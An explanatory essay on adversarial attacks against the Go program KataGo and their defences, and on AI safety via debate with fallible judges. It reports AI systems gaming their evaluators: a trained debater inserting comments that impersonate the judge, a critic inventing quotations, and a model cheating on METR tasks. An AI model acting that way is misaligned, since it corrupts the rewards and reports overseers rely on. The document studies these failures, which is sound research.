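KataGo's exploitability is how much it loses to the best possible opponent strategy. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the players alternate colours, two perfect players would average 0. KataGo with 4,096 visits averages −0.91 against the cyclic adversary, so its exploitability is at least 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. With ten million visits, the estimated lower bound is 0.44, but this comes from only 50 games, and the true bound could be as low as 0.15.

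Timbers and colleagues warned that this measure is crude, since one line of play that beats the program can push it to the maximum. But the cyclic attack works from an ordinary empty board in many different games, not just one line of play, and a person can learn it. It is hard to call KataGo close to optimal when a strong amateur can beat it this way nearly every time.

The losses matter less for the claim that KataGo is superhuman. An alternative title considered for *Go has been un-solved* said that there were probably no superhuman Go programs yet. Some commenters objected that people had won only with a strategy that a machine had found using a large amount of computation. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer with their wins. Both views are reasonable, but they are about what should count as a human victory. In ordinary matches,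 KataGo still beats everyone who doesn't use the attack.

### The adversary learned from the same referee

Defenders of cheap referees can reasonably reply that the adversary learned to beat KataGo from game results supplied by the same kind of referee. No human showed it how to build a ring or told it that KataGo misjudges rings, so the results contained enough information to expose the flaw. On this view, self-play failed because it hardly ever reached positions with large rings, and because the network applied a rule to them that works only in other positions.

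The passing games support this. Near the end of those games, KataGo's predictions of the final score were off by about 223 points (root-mean-square error), while the adversary's were off by less than 2. The adversary's network was far smaller and had learned from the same scoring, so neither the referee nor the network's size prevented KataGo from predicting the score accurately. The comparison is less clear for rings. In four of the ten losses by the cyclic adversary that the expert reviewed, the adversary could have captured the ring within a move or two but didn't. This was partly because it modeled KataGo as playing without search, but it may also misjudge rings to some degree.

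The adversary had more to learn from than the referee's verdicts. It could run KataGo's network during its search, and it used KataGo's ownership targets and hand-made inputs. People also chose its sequence of opponents and blocked the passing trick so that it would look for a different attack. None of this showed it which moves were good, so the reply still holds, but a bare verdict at the end of each game would probably not have been enough to find the attack with this much compute.

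The reply is also limited because, although one program learned to exploit rings from the referee's verdicts, training on those verdicts has not yet produced a superhuman Go program that can't be beaten this way. Wu added ring positions to KataGo's self-play, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that newly trained cyclic attacks still beat the resulting program.

The adversary also learned little about Go. It had much the same learning method as KataGo and the same referee, but KataGo became the strongest public Go program, while the adversary remained a beginner with one trick that beat KataGo. The difference came mainly from their opponents. Training on wins and losses rewards whatever beats the current opponent, so the referee alone can't explain KataGo's strength. KataGo also needed opponents that punished a wide range of mistakes. Copies of itself did this well, except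 where they all made the same mistake.

Accepting this defence therefore means giving up the claim that strong self-play under a perfect referee comes close to optimal play. It also means giving up some of the reassurance in Irving and colleagues' example of the novice, who judges a move by watching two strong programs play the game out. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black has several separate groups and can always win by following a simple rule, which is to connect two groups whenever White plays between them. When KataGo played against itself from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. The referee scored every game correctly, but a novice who watched one of Black's losses would have concluded that White had the better position.

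## Attempts to remove the weaknesses

If KataGo misjudges rings because self-play rarely produces them, the obvious remedy is to produce them deliberately. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. KataGo plays both sides, and the same rules engine as before determines the winner, so judging a game takes no extra effort. People choose only the starting positions of these games and don't tell the program which group to capture. Wu later added other ring positions that online players had found, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

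This training worked against the attack that had prompted it. By December 2023, the original cyclic adversary no longer won any games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, asked whether KataGo had learned to handle rings in general or only the kinds it had practised. To find out, they took existing adversaries and trained them further against the newer networks:

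| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | New adversary's wins, 4,096 visits | Wins, 65,536 visits | Extra training for the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | | 2,223 GPU-days (from scratch) |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | | 1,155 GPU-days |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% | 1,098 GPU-days |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% | 293 GPU-days |

The first two rows come from the earlier research by Wang and colleagues. The adversaries in the last two rows both started from the one that beat the May 2023 network.

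In February 2024, Wu added positions from the attack in the third row to KataGo's training. By May, that adversary's win rate with 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. But the next adversary, which built larger, oblong rings, needed additional training equal to less than 1% of KataGo's total. It had trained only against KataGo with up to 1,024 visits, yet it still won most of its games when KataGo had 65,536. Tseng and colleagues stopped its training while it was still improving, because games against a deeper search were starting to take a lot of compute.

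The win rates show that practice on one set of rings gave KataGo little protection against others. A person would hardly notice the difference between the rings, since the same defence works against all of them. The rise in win rates doesn't prove that KataGo became easier to beat between 2023 and 2024, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the researchers improved their settings along the way.

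### A new attack without a ring

One of the new attacks on the December 2023 network did not use a ring. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started training from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. After 6% as much training as KataGo, the new adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo with 512 visits.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and then needs to capture one stone back. The superko rule forbids the recapture because it would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary uses the extra time to bring one of its dead groups back to life. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its inputs marks the moves they forbid. Even without the rule, it would have gained nothing by giving the stones away. One possible explanation is that similar exchanges are usually harmless,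 so training rarely rewarded KataGo for learning the exception.

The mistake becomes clear within a few moves, so search corrects it much more easily than mistakes about rings. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo with a single visit, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. After Wu added positions from these games to the training, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

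The same training run exposed a small gap in the referee. The rules of Go can't misjudge a finished game, but Tseng and colleagues stopped games at a move limit to keep them from going on forever, and scored the unfinished board as it stood. A player can learn to aim for such a cutoff, and the adversary learned to prolong many games with ko fights until they reached it. The researchers worried that it might be winning positions it would lose if play continued, so they began counting these games as losses for it. The share of games that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%, and to zero once they made the penalty worse than any ordinary defeat.

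### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's defence depends on someone first discovering an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process by alternating between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. They started with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary and repeated the two steps nine times. In each defence stage, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary strength.

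Each defence quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against its adversary, with 256 visits a move. It rarely reached 100%, although the adversaries played badly by ordinary standards. The final program won about 97% of its training games against the eighth adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained a ninth adversary against this program, and it won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Counting all the computation that went into each side, the ninth adversary used 26% as much as the program.

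All nine adversaries used rings, but they varied the size, the location and especially the group inside. One built a very large inner group, two put kos inside the ring, and the ninth favoured a small diamond of stones. The ninth also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's official December 2023 network, which it had never trained against, so the weakness it found was not limited to the nine rounds.

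Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had not taken part in the rounds:

- One started from the early version of the original adversary. It left many of its own stones open to immediate capture while it surrounded a long ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing some of them, but it connected two parts of the ring instead and filled its own last liberty.
- The other started from the fully trained cyclic adversary and passed on its first few turns before building a ring.

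The two attacks won 81% and 91% of their games against a search of 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% against one of 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore made it harder to find an attack that worked, at least against a deeper search. They also made the final program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. It lost about two thirds of its games against the 2022 network it had started from, though it was still clearly superhuman.

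More rounds might have helped further. The attack stages took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for all the defence stages, and the compute required limited how strong the adversaries could become. Some adversaries in the middle rounds never trained against KataGo at more than 64 visits, so KataGo spent several rounds practising against weak attacks.

### Replacing the convolutional network

Another approach is to change the network. Wu had suspected that convolution leads it to miscount a ring's liberties, and Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a 16-layer vision transformer from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. With 65,536 visits per move, the transformer reached roughly the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

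The original cyclic adversary had never played a transformer, and it won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. A version trained for another 409 GPU-days won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting, and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack.

The transformer had trouble with rings even on small boards. In one 11×11 position that Black should win, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning with 512 visits. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the original position correctly. On a board this small, a lack of layers is unlikely to explain the mistake, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

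The transformer's vulnerability appeared early in training and showed no sign of declining, while the program's ordinary strength kept improving. The same happened with a convolutional network trained in the same way for comparison. This counts against the hope that more self-play alone would eventually remove the weakness.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two designs by alternating convolutional and transformer blocks. They tested the mixed network on 24 openings with a ring already on the board, playing each one 30 times against the original adversary. It lost 23.9% of these games, while a convolutional network lost 70.4%. Both had learned from human games, so practice against the attack can't explain the difference.

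The mixed design therefore seems to help with recognising rings. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, so they tested only its resistance to a known attack. KataGo's December 2023 network did even better against the original adversary, but a newly trained adversary still won nearly two thirds of its games against that network.

### Why self-play needs different opponents

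In self-play, a mistake loses a game only if the opponent exploits it. Suppose one game in 1,000 contains a large ring that could be captured, and a copy of the program that considers the ring safe finds the capture one time in 20. Then the mistake loses only one game in 20,000. In the other games with rings, both players overlook the capture, and a win may even reinforce the wrong evaluation. Wu's starting positions make the rings more frequent. An adversary makes both the rings and the captures more frequent, because it has learned to build rings and capture them.

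Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have found the easy exploits already, since a program that discovers one will use it against its copies until they learn to defend. The weaknesses that remain are those that a copy is unlikely to find. Training only against an adversary isn't enough either, because a program can learn to beat it without becoming good at Go. The following table illustrates this with invented average results for the player on the left, where 1 is a certain win and −1 a certain loss:

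| | Strong program | Ring attacker | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong program | 0 | −0.9 | 1 |
| Ring attacker | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |
| Beginner | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If each new program is trained to be the best response to the latest opponent, training cycles from the strong program to the ring attacker, then to the beginner, and back to the strong program.

Policy-space response oracles, a method Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this by keeping the earlier players. It fills in a table of results like the one above, calculates the optimal way to mix the players in it, and trains a new player against that mixture. It then adds the new player to the table and repeats the process.

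Here the process might begin with only the strong program. The best response is the ring attacker, which beats it. With both in the table, the optimal mixture uses only the attacker, so the beginner joins next. The optimal mixture of all three is then about 34.5% strong program, 34.5% ring attacker and 31% beginner, and each of the three players averages zero against this mixture.

A better player now has to do well against all of them. For example, a program that played like the strong one but could also capture the attacker's inner group would tie with the strong program and beat the other two, averaging about 0.66 against the mixture. Training on the mixture therefore rewards fixing the weakness while keeping ordinary strength, whereas training on the attacker alone would reward the beginner just as much.

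With a finite number of strategies and exact best responses, this process eventually reaches an optimal mixture. In Go, a program has to learn the responses, and it may miss the best one. If no new player does better against the current mixture, the mixture may be optimal, or training may have failed to find its weakness.

Tseng and colleagues propose the method as a possible remedy but did not test it. Their nine rounds already provided part of its intended benefit, since KataGo's training data kept games from all the earlier rounds and each defence could usually still beat the earlier adversaries. The next adversary won with a ring that KataGo had not practised against, so forgetting was not the main problem. A population would help with this only if its attackers differed enough from each other, and finding even one attacker had taken the most computation in every round.

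### Measuring resistance to a new attack

Timbers and colleagues' learned best response trains an attacker against a frozen program. It can be used to find new opponents for training and to test the trained program. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker won 90% of its games against the AlphaZero copy without search and 65% when the copy had 800 visits. They estimate that the copy at 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

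A program that has trained against an attacker should face a new one in the final test, as in Tseng and colleagues' experiments. They also give a definition of how much training an attack needs. Let $C(\pi')$ be the computation used to train an attacker $\pi'$. The robustness of a program $\pi$ at level $p$ is then

$$R_p(\pi) = \min\{C(\pi') : \pi' \text{ wins at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games against } \pi\},$$

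where the attacker may use no more computation per move than the program does. At $p = 0.5$, this can't exceed the cost of training $\pi$ itself, because an equally strong copy would win half the games.

Every successful attack gives an upper limit on this number. For instance, the ninth adversary won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits, so at $p = 0.41$ its opponent's robustness is at most 26% of the compute used to train that opponent. A failed attack gives no lower limit, since a different starting point or a longer run might have succeeded.

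Tests of this kind also take a lot of compute because, as the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out, Timbers and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both rely on tree search. The thesis presents a method that uses less compute by searching directly for situations in which an agent does badly, without training an opponent.

### Are the weaknesses running out?

On a hopeful reading, each defence leaves fewer weaknesses and makes them harder to find. *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the experiments, reports that the new attacks took more training than an attack on the undefended KataGo. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggested to Tseng and colleagues that fewer shapes still worked. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce this adversary's attack at 512 visits. When Wu added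 positions from the attack to the training, KataGo learned to resist them faster than it had learned to resist the original attack.

The less hopeful reading is that each patch covers one group of positions and leaves many similar ones uncovered. The large-ring adversary is the strongest evidence for this. It beat the network that had received the most defensive training, and Pelrine needed only three attempts to copy its strategy successfully against the December 2023 network, which had 4,096 visits a move.

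The two readings rest partly on different measures of the compute used to train an adversary. An adversary's total compute includes the training of the older adversary it started from, and by that measure the later attacks took more than the first. But someone who already has an older adversary needs only the compute for the additional training, which was much lower for the latest attack than for the earlier ones. For KataGo's networks up to May 2024, the less hopeful reading therefore has better support. The nine-round experiment gives the hopeful reading some support too, since the two adversaries from outside the rounds did poorly at 4,096 visits. To compare the networks fairly, researchers would have to train adversaries from the same starting point to the same win rate against each one, and nobody has published such a comparison.

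No one appears to have published a test of KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks against a newly trained adversary. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024. In 2026 KataGo also released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, describes them as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. But the announcement is about ordinary analysis, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also strong in ordinary games, so it doesn't show whether the new networks can handle unfamiliar rings.

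## Whether the result extends to judges other than game rules

KataGo learned from correctly scored games and still misjudged rings of stones. A person judging a debate, or a language model grading another model's answers, will also give some wrong verdicts, and the players can learn to seek out those errors.

### Four advantages of the rules of Go

The rules of Go always identify the winner correctly, and the players cannot change them. Applying them takes almost no computation, and winning is the whole aim of the game. A human judge in the debate proposal has none of these advantages in full.

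Irving and colleagues expect human judges to make mistakes. Their proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can settle whether this holds in a particular setting. If it does, a judge who would often be wrong alone does little harm, because the honest side can correct the mistakes. But they name several kinds of question where the honest side might fail. An answer may rest on many weak pieces of evidence, while a debate examines only one line of argument. Predictions about random processes are also difficult, because a dishonest debater can describe a series of plausible events that together lead to a very unlikely outcome, and the opponent may find no single step to object to. Irving and colleagues left open how a debate should deal with this.

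A statement in a debate is meant to change the judge's mind, whereas a move in Go doesn't affect how the referee counts the board. Irving and colleagues consider the possibility that a powerful system could talk the judge into something dangerous, or break into the software that runs the debate so that both debaters always win. They suggest keeping statements short, so that manipulating the judge would take several statements and the opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. This helps only if the opponent notices the manipulation and the judge is still willing to listen.

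Human verdicts are also expensive. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) paid participants $4.50 each to judge one debate in a session of about 15 minutes. At that rate, verdicts on the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run would cost about $22 million and take 1.2 million hours. To limit the expense, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates. They expect this model can be weaker than the debaters, since judging should be easier than debating. But the debaters would then learn to get favorable verdicts from the model, and could exploit its mistakes as well as the human's.

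Winning is the goal in Go, whereas debate uses it as a means of getting a true answer. In a 2019 mathematical analysis of debate, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey point out that few problems arrive as two-player zero-sum games. Go already has players, turns and scoring, but someone has to invent them for a question such as where to go on holiday, and those choices can affect which answer wins. For example, whoever speaks last may have an advantage. Irving and colleagues suggest giving the other side extra points, like komi in Go, but this requires judges who can give a score instead of just naming a winner.

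### Proof checkers and automatic tests

DeepMind's AlphaProof comes close to keeping all four advantages outside games. It learned to write mathematical proofs by a method based on AlphaZero's, and its referee was Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is very reliable, takes little compute to run, and isn't affected by how persuasively a proof is worded. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated them into Lean's language.

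This is good evidence that a referee that takes little compute can train a program to reason well about more than board positions. But someone has to state the goal formally first, and if they translate it wrongly, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Few questions that people would want to settle by debate have a formal statement.

Other automatic graders leave more doubt than the rules of Go about what counts as success. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. Such a run can meet the literal conditions for success while defeating the purpose of the task, so the evaluator has to decide whether to count it. Go doesn't require that decision, because the player with more points wins, however odd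 the moves were.

### A weak classifier as the judge

In their own 2018 experiment, Irving and colleagues used a deliberately weak judge. Two players see a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection, but the judge does not. One player claims the true digit and the other a false one. They take turns revealing single pixels of the written strokes, four or six in total. The judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels, then decides which claim better fits the revealed pixels.

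| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change the lie | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages give the share of images for which the true digit won. The test was hard on the honest player, because Irving and colleagues let the liar try all nine wrong digits on each image and counted the image as lost if any of them worked. The comparison with random pixels is still reasonable, because there too the judge is right only if the true digit scores higher than all nine others.

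Much of the improvement comes from making the liar commit to one digit. If the liar claims a 7, the honest player can reveal the pixels that best rule out a 7. Without that commitment, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so the honest player has to rule out nine digits with the same few pixels.

The experiment shows that skilful players can get much better answers out of a weak judge. It doesn't show that players can learn to do this, because Irving and colleagues did not train them. The players chose pixels by tree search, with 10,000 simulations a move, and used the judge to evaluate each simulation. With six moves a game, nine possible lies and three repeats of each game, that comes to about 1.6 million calls to the judge for a single image, far more than a human judge could answer.

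Strong play didn't remove the judge's mistakes. When the judge saw random pixels, it confused many pairs of digits, but when players chose the pixels, the lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because players could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so an honest player couldn't refute a false 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. With six pixels, a search that played close to optimally still gave the wrong digit for 11.1% of the images. Optimal play in Go reveals a position's true value because the referee defines that value, but here the true digit was independent of the judge, so better play could still lead to the wrong answer.

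The players' only advantage over the judge was that they could see the image. Irving and colleagues used this advantage as a stand-in for greater intelligence. Neither player could lie about a pixel, and the judge didn't have to follow an argument.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Arguments in words raised a problem that the pixel game could not show. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests of debate in which people were both the debaters and the judges. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to block them. For example, cross-examination can counter a debater who uses an ambiguous term and settles its meaning only after hearing the objection. But a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments".

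Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither she nor Bob, the opposing debater, can tell which. Even if Bob knows from other evidence that her answer is false, he has to choose a step to attack, and his chance of choosing the faulty one is 1 in 1,000. If he chooses any other, the judge correctly finds nothing wrong with it, and Alice wins. The judge can't award Bob the win for saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a correct argument.

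Bob is in a position a little like that of a Go program that fails to detect that a group is lost. When KataGo played against itself from the hand-built position that Black can win by following a simple rule, Black often lost, although the referee made no mistake. In both cases, the side that should have won didn't find the right line, so a correct verdict at the end was misleading evidence about the claim at the start.

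The two failures call for different remedies, though. KataGo doesn't detect the threat to its ring until just before the capture. Then the stones come off the board, and a program that trains on such games can learn from the loss. Bob already knows that Alice's argument has a flaw, but if he attacks the wrong step, the rest of the debate doesn't reveal which step was flawed, so he has little to learn from. More training may not help at all if finding the flaw requires an intractable calculation, such as factoring a very large number.

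### Protocols that limit the honest side's work

The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the debate about counting primes, an honest Alice has to know exactly how many primes are in each half of the range. Counting the primes up to a 200-digit limit would take far too long on any computer, even with the fastest known method.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for debate rules that let the honest side win with a realistic amount of computation. They attributed AlphaZero's success to how easy it is to verify who has won a game of Go, and wanted verification to be as easy for tasks that depend on human judgement, such as drafting a contract.

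Human judgement is harder to build into a proof than the rules of Go. The rules are a short program that anyone can inspect, whereas human judgement is a black box that gives answers without showing the steps behind them. Complexity theorists have proved that a single powerful prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but this result is false in general for computations that consult a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by having two provers compete.

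In their protocols, one debater reasons in small steps that a person could check. The opponent works through the same task and points to a step where the two versions differ, and the human judges only that step. For a task that takes $T$ steps and a limited amount of memory, the honest side needs computation on the order of $T \log T$, hardly more than the task itself requires. The human answers the same number of questions however large $T$ is. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power, and it also covers human judges whose answers vary at random.

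An obfuscated argument doesn't work here because the honest debater can carry out every step itself. However, the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that a careful human could check in full, even if the human reads only a small part of it, and to predict how a human would judge each step. A model that reaches its answers much as AlphaGo Zero's policy network rates moves, without giving reasons, might have no such reasoning to write down.

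*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to debates that examine only part of an argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on it. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

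In the example with 1,000 steps, Bob can assign each step a probability of 0.999. Nobody can improve on that estimate without knowing which step is wrong, so Alice cannot attack his estimates, even though her argument as a whole is certainly false. Bob therefore no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can win on average against a dishonest Alice using about as much computation as she does.

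A sound argument with 1,000 necessary steps looks almost the same. Each step should have a probability of 1, and Bob's figure is only 0.001 lower. If Alice can't show that the estimates are too low, she loses even though she is right. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. An argument supported by many tests can be stable, because a little doubt about each test leaves the conclusion likely. Alice may be unable to find a stable argument for some true claims, and the protocol rejects those claims. The July 2026 version of the theorem corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

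The proof also has Alice fix her strategy before Bob constructs his reply. In self-play, both strategies change at once, and the theorem doesn't establish whether training will reach the strategies it describes.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to follow this protocol on questions about long passages of text. Larger models checked the last subclaim of each debate. Training produced no clear improvement. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from its starting model. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

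Guan and Hou attribute the result to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what this kind of training can learn. That may be right, but they also list small models, short debates and noisy rewards as likely causes, and any of these could explain it. They did not test obfuscated arguments, so the experiment is better evidence of how hard the protocol is to train than of whether it solves the problem it was designed for.

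### Language models debating before weaker judges

In experiments from 2022 to 2024, debate helped most reliably when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Without that advantage, the results were mixed. More recent experiments instead use debaters that are more capable than the judge, which is closer to the situation Irving and colleagues had in mind.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy defended a true statement and the other a false one. Each spoke three times, for at most 100 words. In five experiments with human judges, 507 people each chose between the two statements before and after reading a single debate.

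In the main experiment, debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants instead questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Debate therefore seems to have helped people correct false beliefs, but with about 100 participants per experiment, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues got better results from panels that used weighted voting, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

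Debate helped language-model judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Both models were already right most of the time, so debate could change more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

Debate results may differ between models partly because some debaters are no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helped only when the debaters were better at this than the judge. A Go program is always far better than the rules engine at choosing moves, but a larger language model is not necessarily better than a smaller one at spotting errors.

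Liu and colleagues tested whether style can sway human judges. They wrote debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's arguments to add logical fallacies, jargon or length, or to fix an early impression in the judge's mind. Across 369 participants, these changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points, and the experiment was too small to establish an effect for any one technique.

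The design probably made manipulation look more effective in some ways and less in others. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy. But nobody had trained the debaters to win. AlphaZero became strong by learning what worked over millions of games, and debaters trained that way would probably find better techniques than the ones Liu and colleagues chose.

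### What happens when the debaters learn

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early attempt to train debaters by self-play. It used reading-comprehension questions and assigned each debater a side. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to AlphaZero's method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained one model to argue both sides of a debate about competition mathematics, with a smaller, fixed model as the judge.

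One copy of the model, Alice, solves a problem, and the other, Bob, criticises the solution. The judge reads both and gives eight independent verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Her reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. They compared debate with training in which the judge saw Alice's solution alone, and with training on the correct answers:

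| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a criticism | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The two-point difference is small, and it comes from four training runs with debate and three without. The results from later in training matter more. Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, which is known as reward hacking. She learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. With Bob, her accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability would be valuable to someone who had no correct answers and so couldn't tell when to stop training.

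Self-play seems to have been important. When Kenton and colleagues used a critic that didn't learn, debate did no better than training without a critic. They cite conflicting evidence from researchers who selected the best of many sampled answers instead of training the model. In that experiment, a critic helped, but optimising it added little. Kenton and colleagues also played earlier versions of Alice and Bob against later ones and saw no clear cycling.

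Debate training worked only after Bob, the critic, was limited to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrain them. But a word limit can also hurt an honest critic, who may need more space to explain a subtle error. The rules of Go provided useful training without any such limit on a player.

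The judge was also much closer to the players' level than a Go referee is. It could solve 66.7% of the new problems itself, whereas a rules engine can't choose a good move. In another test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Alice then exploited it faster, and Bob won verdicts by inventing quotations from her solution. When Alice was allowed to reply to Bob, her accuracy rose almost to what it had been with the stronger judge. This gives some support to the idea that a longer debate can compensate for a weaker judge, though Alice's replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

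When the judge is fallible, players can also learn to please the judge, which is easier than learning the task. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to please the judge carried over to new problems more readily than learning mathematics did. They suggest that players can exploit the same mistakes by the judge on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A Go program can find a shortcut that beats one opponent, but no choice of moves will cause the final board to be scored incorrectly.

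The most direct evidence on whether truth is easier to defend comes from two experiments in which Kenton and colleagues trained Bob, a debater, with the correct answers. In one, Bob only had to say whether Alice was right, and he learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, and he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy.
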